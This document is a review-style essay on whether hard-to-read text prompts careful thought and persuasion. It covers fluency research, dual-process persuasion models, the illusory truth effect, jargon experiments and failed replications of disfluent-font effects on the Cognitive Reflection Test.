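# Cognitive disfluency, systematic processing and persuasion

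## What fluency and systematic processing mean

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a piece of information, and disfluency is the feeling that doing so is hard. Psychologists began to study these feelings systematically in the 1980s, in research on memory. They found that a word or name can seem familiar just because it was easy to process. Since then they have studied how ease and difficulty affect liking, trust, belief and learning.

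A large body of work finds that people prefer easy text and are more likely to believe it. A smaller body of work holds that difficulty makes people stop and think, so a hard text might teach, or even persuade, better than an easy one. If that is right, and if AI-written text is hard to read, the difficulty could help explain why such text persuades people. But the idea is easy to test badly, because "difficulty" can mean a property of the text, a feeling in the reader or a failure to understand, and studies do not always distinguish between these.

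### Text, feeling and understanding

*Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or difficulty in mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. So defined, fluency is a feeling people have about their own thinking, and the page they are reading is only one of its causes.

There are many ways to cause it. Take an invented sentence from a leaflet:

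> The city should close the bridge because its cables are rusting.

Here it is with perceptual disfluency, meaning difficulty that comes from how text looks:

> ThE cItY sHoUlD cLoSe ThE bRiDgE bEcAuSe ItS cAbLeS aRe RuStInG.

Experimenters more often use a faint or unusual font, but the principle is the same: every word stays put. Linguistic complexity is difficulty that comes from the wording:

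> Municipal authorities should discontinue operation of the bridge, consequent upon the progressive oxidation of its suspension members.

The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the years of schooling needed to understand a text. The plain sentence scores about grade 5 and the wordy one about grade 19. The version in jumbled capitals scores the same grade 5 as the original because the formula doesn't measure appearance.

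Those grades measure properties of the text, but how hard a text feels also depends on the reader. A bridge engineer might find the wordy sentence easy. Winkielman and colleagues note that people often judge ease relative to what they expected, so a dense paragraph in a legal contract may not seem unusually dense. They also describe "unfelt" fluency, where the speed of processing affects how much people like something even though they don't notice the speed. Experimenters therefore can't conclude from slow reading times alone that anyone felt a text was difficult.

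Failing to understand a sentence is different from finding it hard to read. A reader who doesn't realise that "suspension members" are the cables has missed the reason for closing the bridge, however easy or hard the sentence felt. Material can also feel easier or harder without being understood any better or worse. Serra's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* summarises laboratory research in which learners rate their own knowledge higher when material seems easy and lower when it seems hard, even when their later test scores show no such pattern.

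Changing a text's words usually changes its argument as well, unlike changing its font. The phrase "progressive oxidation" might suggest that an engineer wrote the leaflet, or that the writer is showing off. Winkielman and colleagues make the same point about easy prose, which readers may attribute to a skilled writer or to a simpleton. So an experiment with rare words changes both the difficulty of the text and the reader's impression of its author. Font experiments are less affected by this problem, but they are also less realistic, because leaflets aren't normally printed in jumbled capitals.

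Researchers cite font experiments as evidence about jargon largely because of a 2009 review by the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*. They gathered studies of fonts, pronunciation, wording, memory and much else, and argued that ease has similar effects on judgement wherever it comes from. But different kinds of ease may not be interchangeable. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson and colleagues (2013) distinguish how easily people can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argue that the two have different effects on later reasoning. Given that dispute, a result about fonts is only suggestive evidence about difficult wording.

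### Two accounts of how people change their minds

The claim that difficulty makes people "think more carefully" relies on a concept of careful thought from persuasion research. By the 1970s, nearly every variable studied in that field, even the speaker's expertise, had increased persuasion in some experiments, decreased it in others and had no effect in the rest.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people change their minds because they have examined the reasons given. On the peripheral route, they respond to a cue, such as an attractive speaker or a long list of points, without examining the reasons. Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean careful thinking about information relevant to the issue. They treat it as a continuum, from no thought to close examination of every argument,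 and hold that cues matter less as elaboration increases.

How much people elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation is what they consciously try to do with the message. It rises when the topic affects them personally, and it varies with "need for cognition", a lasting tendency to enjoy thinking things through. Ability depends on factors that help or hinder scrutiny without the reader choosing them. These include background knowledge, distraction and, notably, whether the message is understandable.

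That last item is a problem for the idea that difficulty persuades. In this model, hard text reduces people's ability to examine arguments, which should push them towards cues. For difficulty to promote scrutiny, it would also have to raise motivation by enough to outweigh the reduced ability.

Petty and Cacioppo also warn against equating effort with elaboration. In their thought experiment, two groups receive the same personally important message, but one group's copy has distracting labels scattered through the text. Those readers would work harder but quite possibly weigh the arguments less well. A hard-to-read font could plausibly do the same.

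The rival account is Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes systematic processing as trying to understand the available information thoroughly through attention and reasoning. It corresponds to Petty and Cacioppo's central route. Heuristic processing means applying a learned shortcut to an easily noticed cue, such as "experts know best," "most people can't be wrong" or "a longer argument is a stronger one."

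Chaiken explains the choice between shortcuts and systematic processing in terms of confidence. People prefer less effort, but they also want to be confident enough in their judgement for the purpose at hand. If a shortcut makes them confident enough, they stop there. Otherwise, they go on to systematic processing until they are, provided they have the time and knowledge. Their motivation to do so is roughly the size of the gap between the confidence they have and the confidence they want. The gap grows when the stakes raise the confidence they want, or when something lowers the confidence they have.

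This fits the disfluency hypothesis more easily. A feeling of difficulty might make readers less confident that they have understood a text, which would widen the gap and lead them to think more. In a loosely similar case, Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people with an unimportant task normally relied on shortcuts, but processed systematically when a message's content contradicted the cue. However, a contradiction gives people something specific to think about, unlike a faint font.

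The two models also differ over whether both kinds of processing can occur together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say they can, and that a cue may affect how people interpret the arguments. They describe the elaboration likelihood model as treating its two routes as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong, since Petty and Cacioppo's continuum allows a mixture of the two.

### Why careful thought should last

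Under both models, attitudes should last longer when they come from thinking about arguments. Petty and Cacioppo argue that readers draw on what they already know about the issue each time they consider an argument, and this repeated use strengthens the links between their beliefs. Responding to a cue may require them to use that knowledge only once. People may also be more confident in an opinion when they notice that they thought hard about it. Chaiken argues that an opinion lasts if the person has thoughts that support it, and someone who agreed because they liked the speaker has few of these.

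In her original test, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then offered two or six arguments for an unpopular position. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one. About ten days later, an experimenter posing as a campus pollster phoned them and asked for their opinions again.

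Among students who had met the likable administrator and did not expect to discuss the topic, the average opinion change fell from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who did expect to discuss it, the change held steady, at 2.48 and then 2.78. This fits the theory that thought-out opinions last. Students who expected a discussion also responded to the number of arguments, and the others responded to the administrator's likability, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant (p = .24 and .25). With 183 students in the analysis, the study offers no more than decent early support for the theory.

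A reader who thinks carefully about a bad argument and rejects it should continue to reject it over time, so the durability of attitudes formed this way does not in itself favour persuasion.

### One process or two?

Outside persuasion research, people often call fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Alter and colleagues (2007) used those terms when they proposed that disfluency acts as an alarm that activates analytic thought. The terms match the persuasion models only loosely. Petty and Cacioppo describe an unprepared student who reasons that "c" has come up twice already, so the answer is probably "b". The student is thinking deliberately, but about test-taking rather than the question.

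The main objection to all such schemes is that persuasion may involve only one process. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, call their alternative the "unimodel". Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener accepts the conclusion because she believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned. Another knows nothing about ozone but accepts the conclusion because he believes that experts are right. The older models assign these listeners to different routes. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that both listeners use an if–then belief to draw a conclusion from evidence, whether that evidence is about freon or about Dr Smith.

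They accept that people sometimes think a lot and sometimes a little, but argue that the amount of thought needed depends on how long, complex or unclear the evidence is, whether it concerns the issue or the speaker. A credential described in dense prose could take more work to process than a one-line argument. Given this objection, we can still ask whether difficult text makes people think harder, but we can't assume that extra thought must go to the arguments and away from the source.

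### The argument-strength test

To test whether people weighed a message's arguments, researchers usually write one version with strong arguments and one with weak arguments, then compare the attitudes they produce. People who examine the arguments should respond quite differently to the two versions, whereas people who ignore them should respond much the same to both. Asking people whether they weighed the arguments is unreliable, and a long reading time could just mean that the text was hard to read.

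The classic example is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). In this study, 145 University of Missouri students listened to a recording that gave either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. Half learned that the exam might start the following year, and half that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The supposed author was either a high-school class or a commission under a Princeton professor. The strong version offered evidence, for instance that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on examples like a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

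The strong and weak versions each had eight arguments and were the same length, so that students could not simply count reasons, as they could have in Chaiken's study. The researchers chose the arguments by pretesting them on other students, who had responded to the strong ones mostly with favourable thoughts and to the weak ones mostly with counterarguments. Pretest ratings showed no difference in how hard the two versions were to follow.

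Students agreed more overall when the arguments were strong. Argument strength had a larger effect on those who might have to sit the exam (p < .02), while the author's expertise had a larger effect on those who would not (p < .05). With only about 18 students per condition, neither result is very strong evidence by itself.

To apply the test to disfluency, a researcher presents both versions in easy and in hard text and asks whether difficulty widens the gap:

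*Effect on scrutiny = (strong − weak, in hard text) − (strong − weak, in easy text)*

Here "strong" and "weak" stand for readers' average agreement with each version. Some invented scores on a nine-point scale show what the outcomes could look like:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard text, more scrutiny | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard text, less scrutiny | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
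| Hard text, readers just dislike it | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the row with more scrutiny, average agreement is 5.5, the same as for easy text. Difficulty has made readers more discerning but no easier to persuade overall. A researcher who used only strong arguments would have seen agreement rise from 6 to 7 and might have concluded that hard text is more persuasive.

A gap of zero on this test could mean that readers didn't bother with the arguments or that they couldn't understand them, so a disfluency study needs a separate comprehension check. Even careful thought can be biased. In an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, motivated participants read about a new answering machine. When the arguments were an ambiguous mix of good and bad, participants' thoughts about the machine tended to be favourable if the description came from *Consumer Reports* and unfavourable if it came from a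 Kmart pamphlet.

Wording makes this even harder to untangle, because the same sentences carry both style and argument. In *Style Versus Substance*, Sparks and Areni (2008) studied hesitant language, with many phrases like "I guess" and "isn't it?". They point out that it could serve as a cue about the speaker, bias how people evaluate the arguments, or distract people from them. They crossed style with argument strength and reading time (five minutes or twenty seconds), and concluded that the role of style depends partly on whether readers can process the details. Jargon and long sentences could plausibly have the same range of effects.

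### The chain from difficult text to persuasion

Hard text could persuade people simply because they take jargon for expertise. The disfluency hypothesis is more specific than that, and needs each of these steps to hold:

1. **Difficult text feels difficult.** Readers may not notice a small obstacle, or may have expected one.
2. **The feeling leads to more effort.** Readers could just as well give up, or fall back on the author's credentials.
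3. **The effort goes into scrutiny of the content.** It could all go into deciphering letters or untangling clauses.
4. **Better scrutiny leads to more learning or persuasion.** Learning requires that readers understand the material and later remember it. Persuasion requires arguments that look better, not worse, on a closer reading.

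## Why easy text usually seems truer

In the four steps above, difficulty makes readers work harder. Most fluency research has found a simpler effect, in which readers hold the difficulty against the text, often without examining it more closely. If hard text has a persuasive advantage, it has to be large enough to outweigh this effect.

### How ease becomes evidence

Suppose someone reads "Osorno is in Chile" and doesn't know whether it is true. The sentence feels easy or hard to read, perhaps because of the print, the wording or a half-remembered map. The reader then attributes this feeling to the statement rather than to the print or their own tiredness. Finally, they interpret the feeling. If the sentence was easy to read, they infer that they may have come across the fact before and that, if so, it is probably true.

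How readers interpret a feeling of ease depends on what they are trying to judge. A review by Schwarz and colleagues (2020) covers effects of ease on judgements of popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty. Someone who takes ease as a sign of truth when checking a fact might take it as a sign of beauty when looking at a poster.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why ease of reading so readily influences judgments of truth. People judge a claim by whether it fits what they know, is coherent, has supporting evidence, comes from a credible source and is believed by others. They can check each of these by examining the details, which takes effort, or they can rely on how easily the claim reads. A claim that contradicts something readers know often makes them stumble, so easy reading is a rough sign that nothing is wrong.

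Treating ease as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, give two reasons why familiar claims are more likely to be true. People mostly tell each other things they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. People should therefore encounter the true version more often than any particular false one.

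To put invented numbers on this, suppose that half of all claims are true, and that true claims feel easy 60% of the time and false ones 40%. The chance that an easy-feeling claim is true is then:

*(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6*

So ease would be weak but real evidence that a statement is true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case with a formal model, in which giving more credence to repeated statements improves accuracy if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. Ease stops being evidence when it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the colour of the ink.

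### Colour contrast

In the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the chance rate, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

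The effect was small. Silva and colleagues put it at d = 0.13, which means the colours moved the average judgement by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. The later estimates they list range from 0.12 in one study to between 1.09 and 1.65 in another.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether the effect is reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies and found that colour contrast had no effect on perceived truth, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster and so did find them easier to process. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. The earlier colour experiment illustrates how people could treat ease of reading as evidence of truth, but it is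 weak support for that idea by itself.

### Repetition

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies of the effect and found a difference of about d = 0.49 between repeated and new statements. A newer, illustrative meta-analysis from the Truth Effect Database (TED), which collects individual responses from studies with open data, gives d = 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84). These studies may not be typical of the field, so 0.70 isn't necessarily the better figure. Both estimates are several times the size of the original colour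 effect.

In the TED studies that asked people to answer "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.8. This would raise the share of people who believe a statement from 50% to about 64%.

People vary a lot around that average, however. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, as the database's statistical model assumes, the reported spread implies that about one person in five would believe repeated statements less than new ones. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* also reports that how much people vary depends on the delay between seeing a statement and judging it.

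Repetition can make even absurd claims seem slightly truer. In one preregistered experiment, participants saw highly implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", five times before judging them. They rated these statements as somewhat truer than new ones, though still more false than true.

Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, but it also leaves a memory of the claim, so this evidence may not apply to easy text in general. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analysed response times and attributed the effect to easier reading, a bias towards answering "true" and faster accumulation of evidence for the statement.

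Other experiments suggest that people don't treat ease from repetition and ease from print as the same thing. An earlier study trained people to reverse the usual link between ease and truth by showing them false statements in clear colours and true ones in faint colours, with feedback on each answer. They then judged faint statements more likely to be true. Silva and colleagues repeated the training with 45 students, using colour for some and repetition for others, and found the link harder to reverse with repetition. In a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust statements in clear colours did not extend that distrust to repeated statements. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) found that repetition matters more for judgements of truth and visual contrast more for judgements of beauty.

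An essay in plain English is easy to read for yet another reason, its wording, and its readers may never have seen its claims before. We therefore can't use the large effect of repetition to estimate how much plain wording would help.

### When the effect shrinks

The second step, where readers take the feeling to be about the statement, is the easiest to interrupt. If they can attribute the difficulty to something else, they have less reason to doubt the claim because of it.

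Warning people about the repetition effect only partly protects them from it. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the effect and asked them to consider whether they had already seen each statement. In the first experiment, this made no significant difference. In the second, the researchers added questions and reminders to make sure people had understood the warning, and the effect shrank but didn't disappear. People who know that repetition can mislead them still don't know how much of their confidence in a particular statement came from it.

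Readers may find it easier to correct for difficult text when they can see why it is difficult. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, gave some readers a text from a printer that was obviously low on toner. They overcompensated for the faint print and judged the author more favourably than readers of the normal copy did. Nadarevic and Aßfalg looked for similar overcompensation and found none, so it's hard to say how common it is.

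Ease also matters less when readers have nothing to compare it with. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) paired claims with related photographs that provided no evidence for them. The photographs made claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with a photograph and some without, but not when each person saw only one kind. Similarly, Dechêne and colleagues found a larger effect of repetition when they compared repeated statements with new ones than when they compared people's first and second ratings of the same statement.

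The laboratory findings may not apply to ordinary reading. Participants in these experiments often switch between easy and hard items every few seconds, whereas a report is usually in one font and style throughout, so its readers may soon get used to how it looks and reads.

### Long words and the author's intelligence

Oppenheimer's paper is mainly about vocabulary. Most of the undergraduates he surveyed admitted to using more complex words to seem intelligent. He tested whether the strategy worked.

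In the first experiment, he took application essays for graduate school and replaced words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words, whether the original essay was good or bad.

Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so readers of the thesaurus-altered texts might have been reacting to misused words rather than long ones. Two further experiments address this. In one, readers saw either a simpler or a more complex published translation of the same passage of Descartes, and judged the simpler version's author to be more intelligent. In the other, Oppenheimer replaced long words in abstracts of sociology dissertations with shorter ones. If clumsy substitution were the whole problem, the simplified abstracts should have done worse, but readers judged their writers to be more intelligent.

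A fourth experiment changed only the font. Readers also judged the author less intelligent when the font was hard to read, which suggests that difficulty can have this effect even when the wording stays the same. Still, these were mostly small experiments with students, and they concerned needless complexity, so they don't imply that a chemist should avoid a necessary term like "polymerisation".

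Oppenheimer's readers were judging authors, not deciding whether to accept an argument. Readers who rely on the source as a cue should find a text less persuasive if they have a low opinion of its author, but his experiments didn't test this.

### Jargon and resistance

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, came closer to measuring persuasion. They gave 650 American adults three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Each paragraph contained either ten jargon terms or simpler replacements for them. Half the participants could see definitions by moving the mouse over underlined terms.

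Jargon lowered felt ease from 5.27 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale, and providing definitions did not significantly change this. The researchers concluded that jargon feels difficult even when readers have access to its meaning. However, they did not measure comprehension, and readers saw the definitions only if they chose to look at them. The scale also included the item "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", which is close to asking whether the paragraph contained jargon.

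The paper also links jargon to greater resistance to the message, higher perceived risk and lower support for the technologies. The resistance questions asked, for instance, whether the messages had tried to pressure the reader or lacked credibility. The evidence comes from mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable affects another by way of a third. For support, the estimated chain has these links:

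- Jargon lowered felt ease by 0.70 points.
- Each point of lost ease went with 0.31 points more resistance.
- Each point of resistance went with 0.39 points less support.

Multiplying these (0.70 × 0.31 × 0.39) gives an indirect effect of jargon on support of about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Bullock and colleagues call this a large effect because the whole model explains 21% of the variation in support. But much of that 21% probably reflects differences between people, since someone who dislikes self-driving cars is likely to resist a message promoting them, however it is worded.

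Only the first link was tested by random assignment. The others are correlations, and causation could run the other way, since sceptical readers may find the text more annoying to read. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causation for the whole chain. They also report no simple comparison of support with and without jargon. In the same analysis, access to definitions was associated with 0.22 points more support, although it hadn't made the text feel easier. Perhaps understanding affects support independently of how easy the text feels.

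### When the topic is urgent

A later experiment with 1,830 people tested whether the effect of jargon depends on how much readers need the information. It ran in May, October and December 2020, with different people each time. Participants read about COVID-19, flood risk or a federal emergency policy, with or without 40 jargon terms, such as "zoonotic pathogen" in place of "germ transmitted from animals to humans".

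Overall, jargon made the text feel harder to read, and that feeling was associated with more resistance and lower credibility. Jargon reduced felt ease most for the emergency policy, by 0.57 points, and least for COVID-19, by 0.25. In May, jargon had no detectable effect on responses to the COVID-19 message. A smaller experiment with 393 people during the pandemic also found that jargon reduced persuasion for the other two topics but not for COVID-19.

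By October the effect had appeared for COVID-19 too. In the main analysis it was strongest that month, when infections were lower than in December, which suggests that people tolerated jargon when the threat was acute. But about a quarter of participants had failed an attention check. Without an adjustment for this, the effect was strongest in December, which suggests that people had grown tired of the subject. The data don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, jargon seems to put motivated readers off less.

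### Courts and masks

Jargon can also signal authority. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, varied the language of two US Supreme Court decisions in a survey experiment. For the less polarising decision, complex language reduced acceptance, but legalistic terms increased it. Perhaps readers expect legal language from a court and take it as a sign that the judges know the law.

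The experiment also varied cues about the source, and complex language reduced their effect. This is some evidence against the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people rely more on cues when a message is hard to understand. The result doesn't show whether readers paid more attention to the legal reasoning or less attention to everything.

The clearest null result comes from *Left Out* by Schnepf, Lux and colleagues (2021), who wrote two texts about face masks with nearly the same content. The simple version said that masks slow "the spread of the virus", while the complex one said that they impede "the transmission of SARS-CoV-2". In a pretest, readers rated the complex text as harder to read (5.09 against 3.02 on a nine-point scale).

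The main study had 605 American participants, and complexity made almost no difference:

| Measure (seven-point scale) | Simple text | Complex text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the message | 5.77 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.38 | 5.36 |
| Trust in science | 5.07 | 5.12 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The study was large enough that its result for trust in the message is hard to reconcile with a true drop of much more than 0.3 points.

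Schnepf and colleagues then looked for effects in subgroups. Among people with a strong tendency to believe in conspiracies, the complex text increased feelings of exclusion, which were associated with lower trust and less willingness to wear a mask. This analysis was exploratory. The researchers also measured conspiracy beliefs *after* people had read the text, and those beliefs differed slightly between the two groups. The finding deserves a follow-up, but it doesn't support the original prediction.

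Timing may be one reason for the null result. *The influence of text complexity on trust and compliance following health-related messages* (Lux and colleagues, 2021) reports that the study ran in January 2021. By then most Americans had heard a great deal about masks, so one more paragraph in either style may not have changed many minds.

### The contrast effect

A hard text can also improve people's opinion of what comes after it. In *Contrast and Assimilation Effects of Processing Fluency*, Shen, Jiang and Adaval (2009) asked people to read a film review in an easy or difficult font, then a product advertisement in an easy font. People liked the product more after the difficult review. They had got used to struggling, so the advertisement felt easier than it otherwise would have, and they attributed that ease to the product.

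The effect depended on people not noticing its cause. It appeared when they formed an impression of the review, but not when they judged the webpage and so paid attention to its design. In a second experiment, people rated the product, then rated the two fonts, and then saw another review and another advertisement. The effect appeared for the first product but not for the second.

The advertisement in the third experiment was for popcorn. A difficult film review made the popcorn more appealing, unless participants had read that they could enjoy the popcorn while watching the film. That connection reversed the effect, so the difficult review made the popcorn less appealing.

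If this extends to longer texts, a dense report could make the plain summary after it feel clearer, but it could also make the summary less appealing because readers see the two as parts of one document. Shen and colleagues tested advertisements, not arguments, so their results don't show which would happen.

### From seeming true to changing minds

The default prediction from this research is that easy text persuades more. If readers treat ease as a sign of truth and competence, plain wording should raise agreement with both strong and weak arguments. Oppenheimer's finding that long words lowered ratings of both good and bad essays fits this, though the quality of an application essay isn't the same as the strength of an argument.

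The prediction is only a default, since some experiments have found the opposite, for instance when difficulty makes a luxury product seem special. We also can't apply it to AI-written text until we know whether readers find that text easy or hard.

The larger gap is in what researchers have measured. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviewed 30 experiments whose outcomes included the truth of aphorisms, the prettiness of drawings and the purchasing power of money. Only five of the studies it covered related to health care. Few people have a prior attitude about whether Osorno is in Chile, so most people can believe the statement without changing their minds.

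In their jargon experiment, Bullock and colleagues asked people about their support for real technologies, but only after they had read the paragraphs. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but without a measure of earlier opinions, the experiment can't show whether an easy text wins over opponents or just makes supporters more enthusiastic. The mask study came closer to measuring change, because participants rated how far the text would affect their willingness to wear a mask compared with before they read it. That measure relies on people's own estimates of how much they had changed, and the simple text had no advantage on it.

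## Whether hard-to-read text makes people think harder

In their review, Schwarz and colleagues say that feelings of ease and difficulty can also influence which strategies people use to process information. If difficulty makes readers switch to a more careful strategy, a hard text with good arguments might make up for the poor first impression it creates. The default prediction leaves out this possibility because it assumes that difficulty only makes readers judge a text less favorably.

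Psychologists have mostly tested this with puzzles. Puzzles have right answers, so researchers can see whether any extra thinking did some good.

### Difficulty as an alarm

Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) set out the idea in *Overcoming Intuition*. On their account, people usually answer with a quick intuition and occasionally correct it with slower, analytic reasoning. A feeling of difficulty works as an alarm that starts the slower kind. Suppose a student gets a maths problem in faint grey print:

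1. The print is hard to read, and the student feels this.
2. The student mistakes the difficulty of reading the problem for difficulty in the problem itself.
3. The first answer that comes to mind now seems less trustworthy.
4. The student thinks again.

This explanation requires students to mistake difficulty reading the print for a sign that their answer may be wrong. A student who blames the printer has no reason to doubt the answer. Similarly, Oppenheimer's readers didn't think less of the author because of faint print once they could see that the toner was low.

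Even when hard-to-read text prompts students to reconsider their first answer, doing so helps only if that answer was wrong and they can find a better one.

### The bat and the ball

The most famous test of the hypothesis used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. The CRT has three maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

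Many people think of 10 cents. But then the bat, at a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars:

*x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10*

*2x = 0.10*

*x = 0.05*

So the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

In the second problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, because the patch doubles on the last day, but the tempting answer is day 24.

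It takes one addition to see that 10 cents is wrong, so the test mainly measures whether people check their first answer, though it also depends on whether they can do the maths. In two experiments in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) told participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Even then, only 2,145 of 5,325 got all three right.

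People who find the CRT difficult tend to score higher on it. This fits the alarm hypothesis, but the cause could easily run the other way, because someone who has just realized that the tempting answer is wrong has a good reason to call the test hard. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) argue from seven studies that people who deliberate know both the right answer and the tempting one, while people who go with their intuition know only the tempting one.

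### The original experiments

In Experiment 1, Alter and colleagues gave the CRT to 40 Princeton undergraduates, half in black 12-point type and half in pale grey 10-point italics. Students solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems in the black type and 2.45 in the grey italics (p = .03). Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, presents the result more strikingly, reporting that 65% of the students with the hard font solved all three problems, compared with 10% of the others.

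In Experiment 3, which used no special font, people who furrowed their brows while making judgements relied less on heuristics and defaults. Frowning can make a task feel effortful without slowing anyone's reading. If the result is sound, the feeling of effort is itself part of what makes people think harder.

In Experiment 4, Alter and colleagues returned to fonts and gave 41 Princeton undergraduates six syllogisms, which are problems about what follows from a set of premises. Students with the hard-to-read font answered 64% correctly and the others 43%, but these figures cover only two of the six syllogisms. The researchers left out two that nearly everyone gets right and two that nearly everyone gets wrong, reasoning that extra thought couldn't change those scores much. That is reasonable, but it leaves 82 answers in total. They report p < .05, although their test statistic, t(39) = 2.01,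 gives a two-sided p of about .051.

### The persuasion experiment

Experiment 2 is the most relevant to persuasion. Alter and colleagues varied whether the lettering was easy or hard to read, and found that people responding to a persuasive message relied less on peripheral cues when it was hard to read.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, hard-to-read text should make people think less hard about the arguments, unless it raises their motivation by more than it reduces their ability to examine them. The alarm hypothesis assumes that the effect on motivation is larger.

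Still, readers can rely less on a cue without becoming easier to persuade. Suppose they rate a product 6 out of 9 when an expert recommends it and 4 when a novice does. When the text is hard to read, the ratings are 5.5 and 4.5. The effect of the cue has halved, from two points to one, but the average rating is still 5 because the expert's recommendation lost as much influence as the novice's gained.

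A weaker cue also doesn't prove that people turned to the arguments, because they might have given less weight to everything. Shah and Oppenheimer (2007), in *Easy does it*, found that people gave a consumer review more weight when it was in a clear font than when it was in a less clear one. In another experiment, they gave more weight to information that was in focus than to information that was blurry. These results can be explained without assuming that difficulty makes people think harder, since people may just use whatever is easy to take in. The Supreme Court experiment, where complex language weakened the source cues, also didn't settle whether people turned to the arguments or gave less weight to everything.

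The argument-strength test could separate these explanations. If hard-to-read text makes people scrutinise a message, the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should grow and the effect of the cue should shrink. If it makes people discount everything, both the difference and the cue's effect should shrink.

Experiment 2 has also attracted less follow-up than Experiments 1 and 4. Meyer and colleagues list attempts to repeat only those two of Alter and colleagues' experiments, so the evidence on whether hard-to-read text makes people think harder comes mostly from maths and logic problems.

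### Seventeen tests of the same three problems

Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, tried to reproduce the effect with several kinds of reasoning problem. In five experiments, hard-to-read print had no effect on accuracy or confidence, though people spent longer on the problems. In two further experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), hard-to-read print improved scores only among people of high cognitive ability.

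Meyer and colleagues then combined the original CRT experiment with three of Thompson's samples and 13 new ones of their own. They had also asked other researchers for unpublished attempts, to avoid counting only the studies that had made it into journals. These are the average scores out of three:

| Experiments | People | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at Princeton | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
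| All 12 on paper, including the original | 1,489 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| All 5 on computers | 5,878 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| All 17 | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard font to 0.05 more. The original experiment found 0.55 more.

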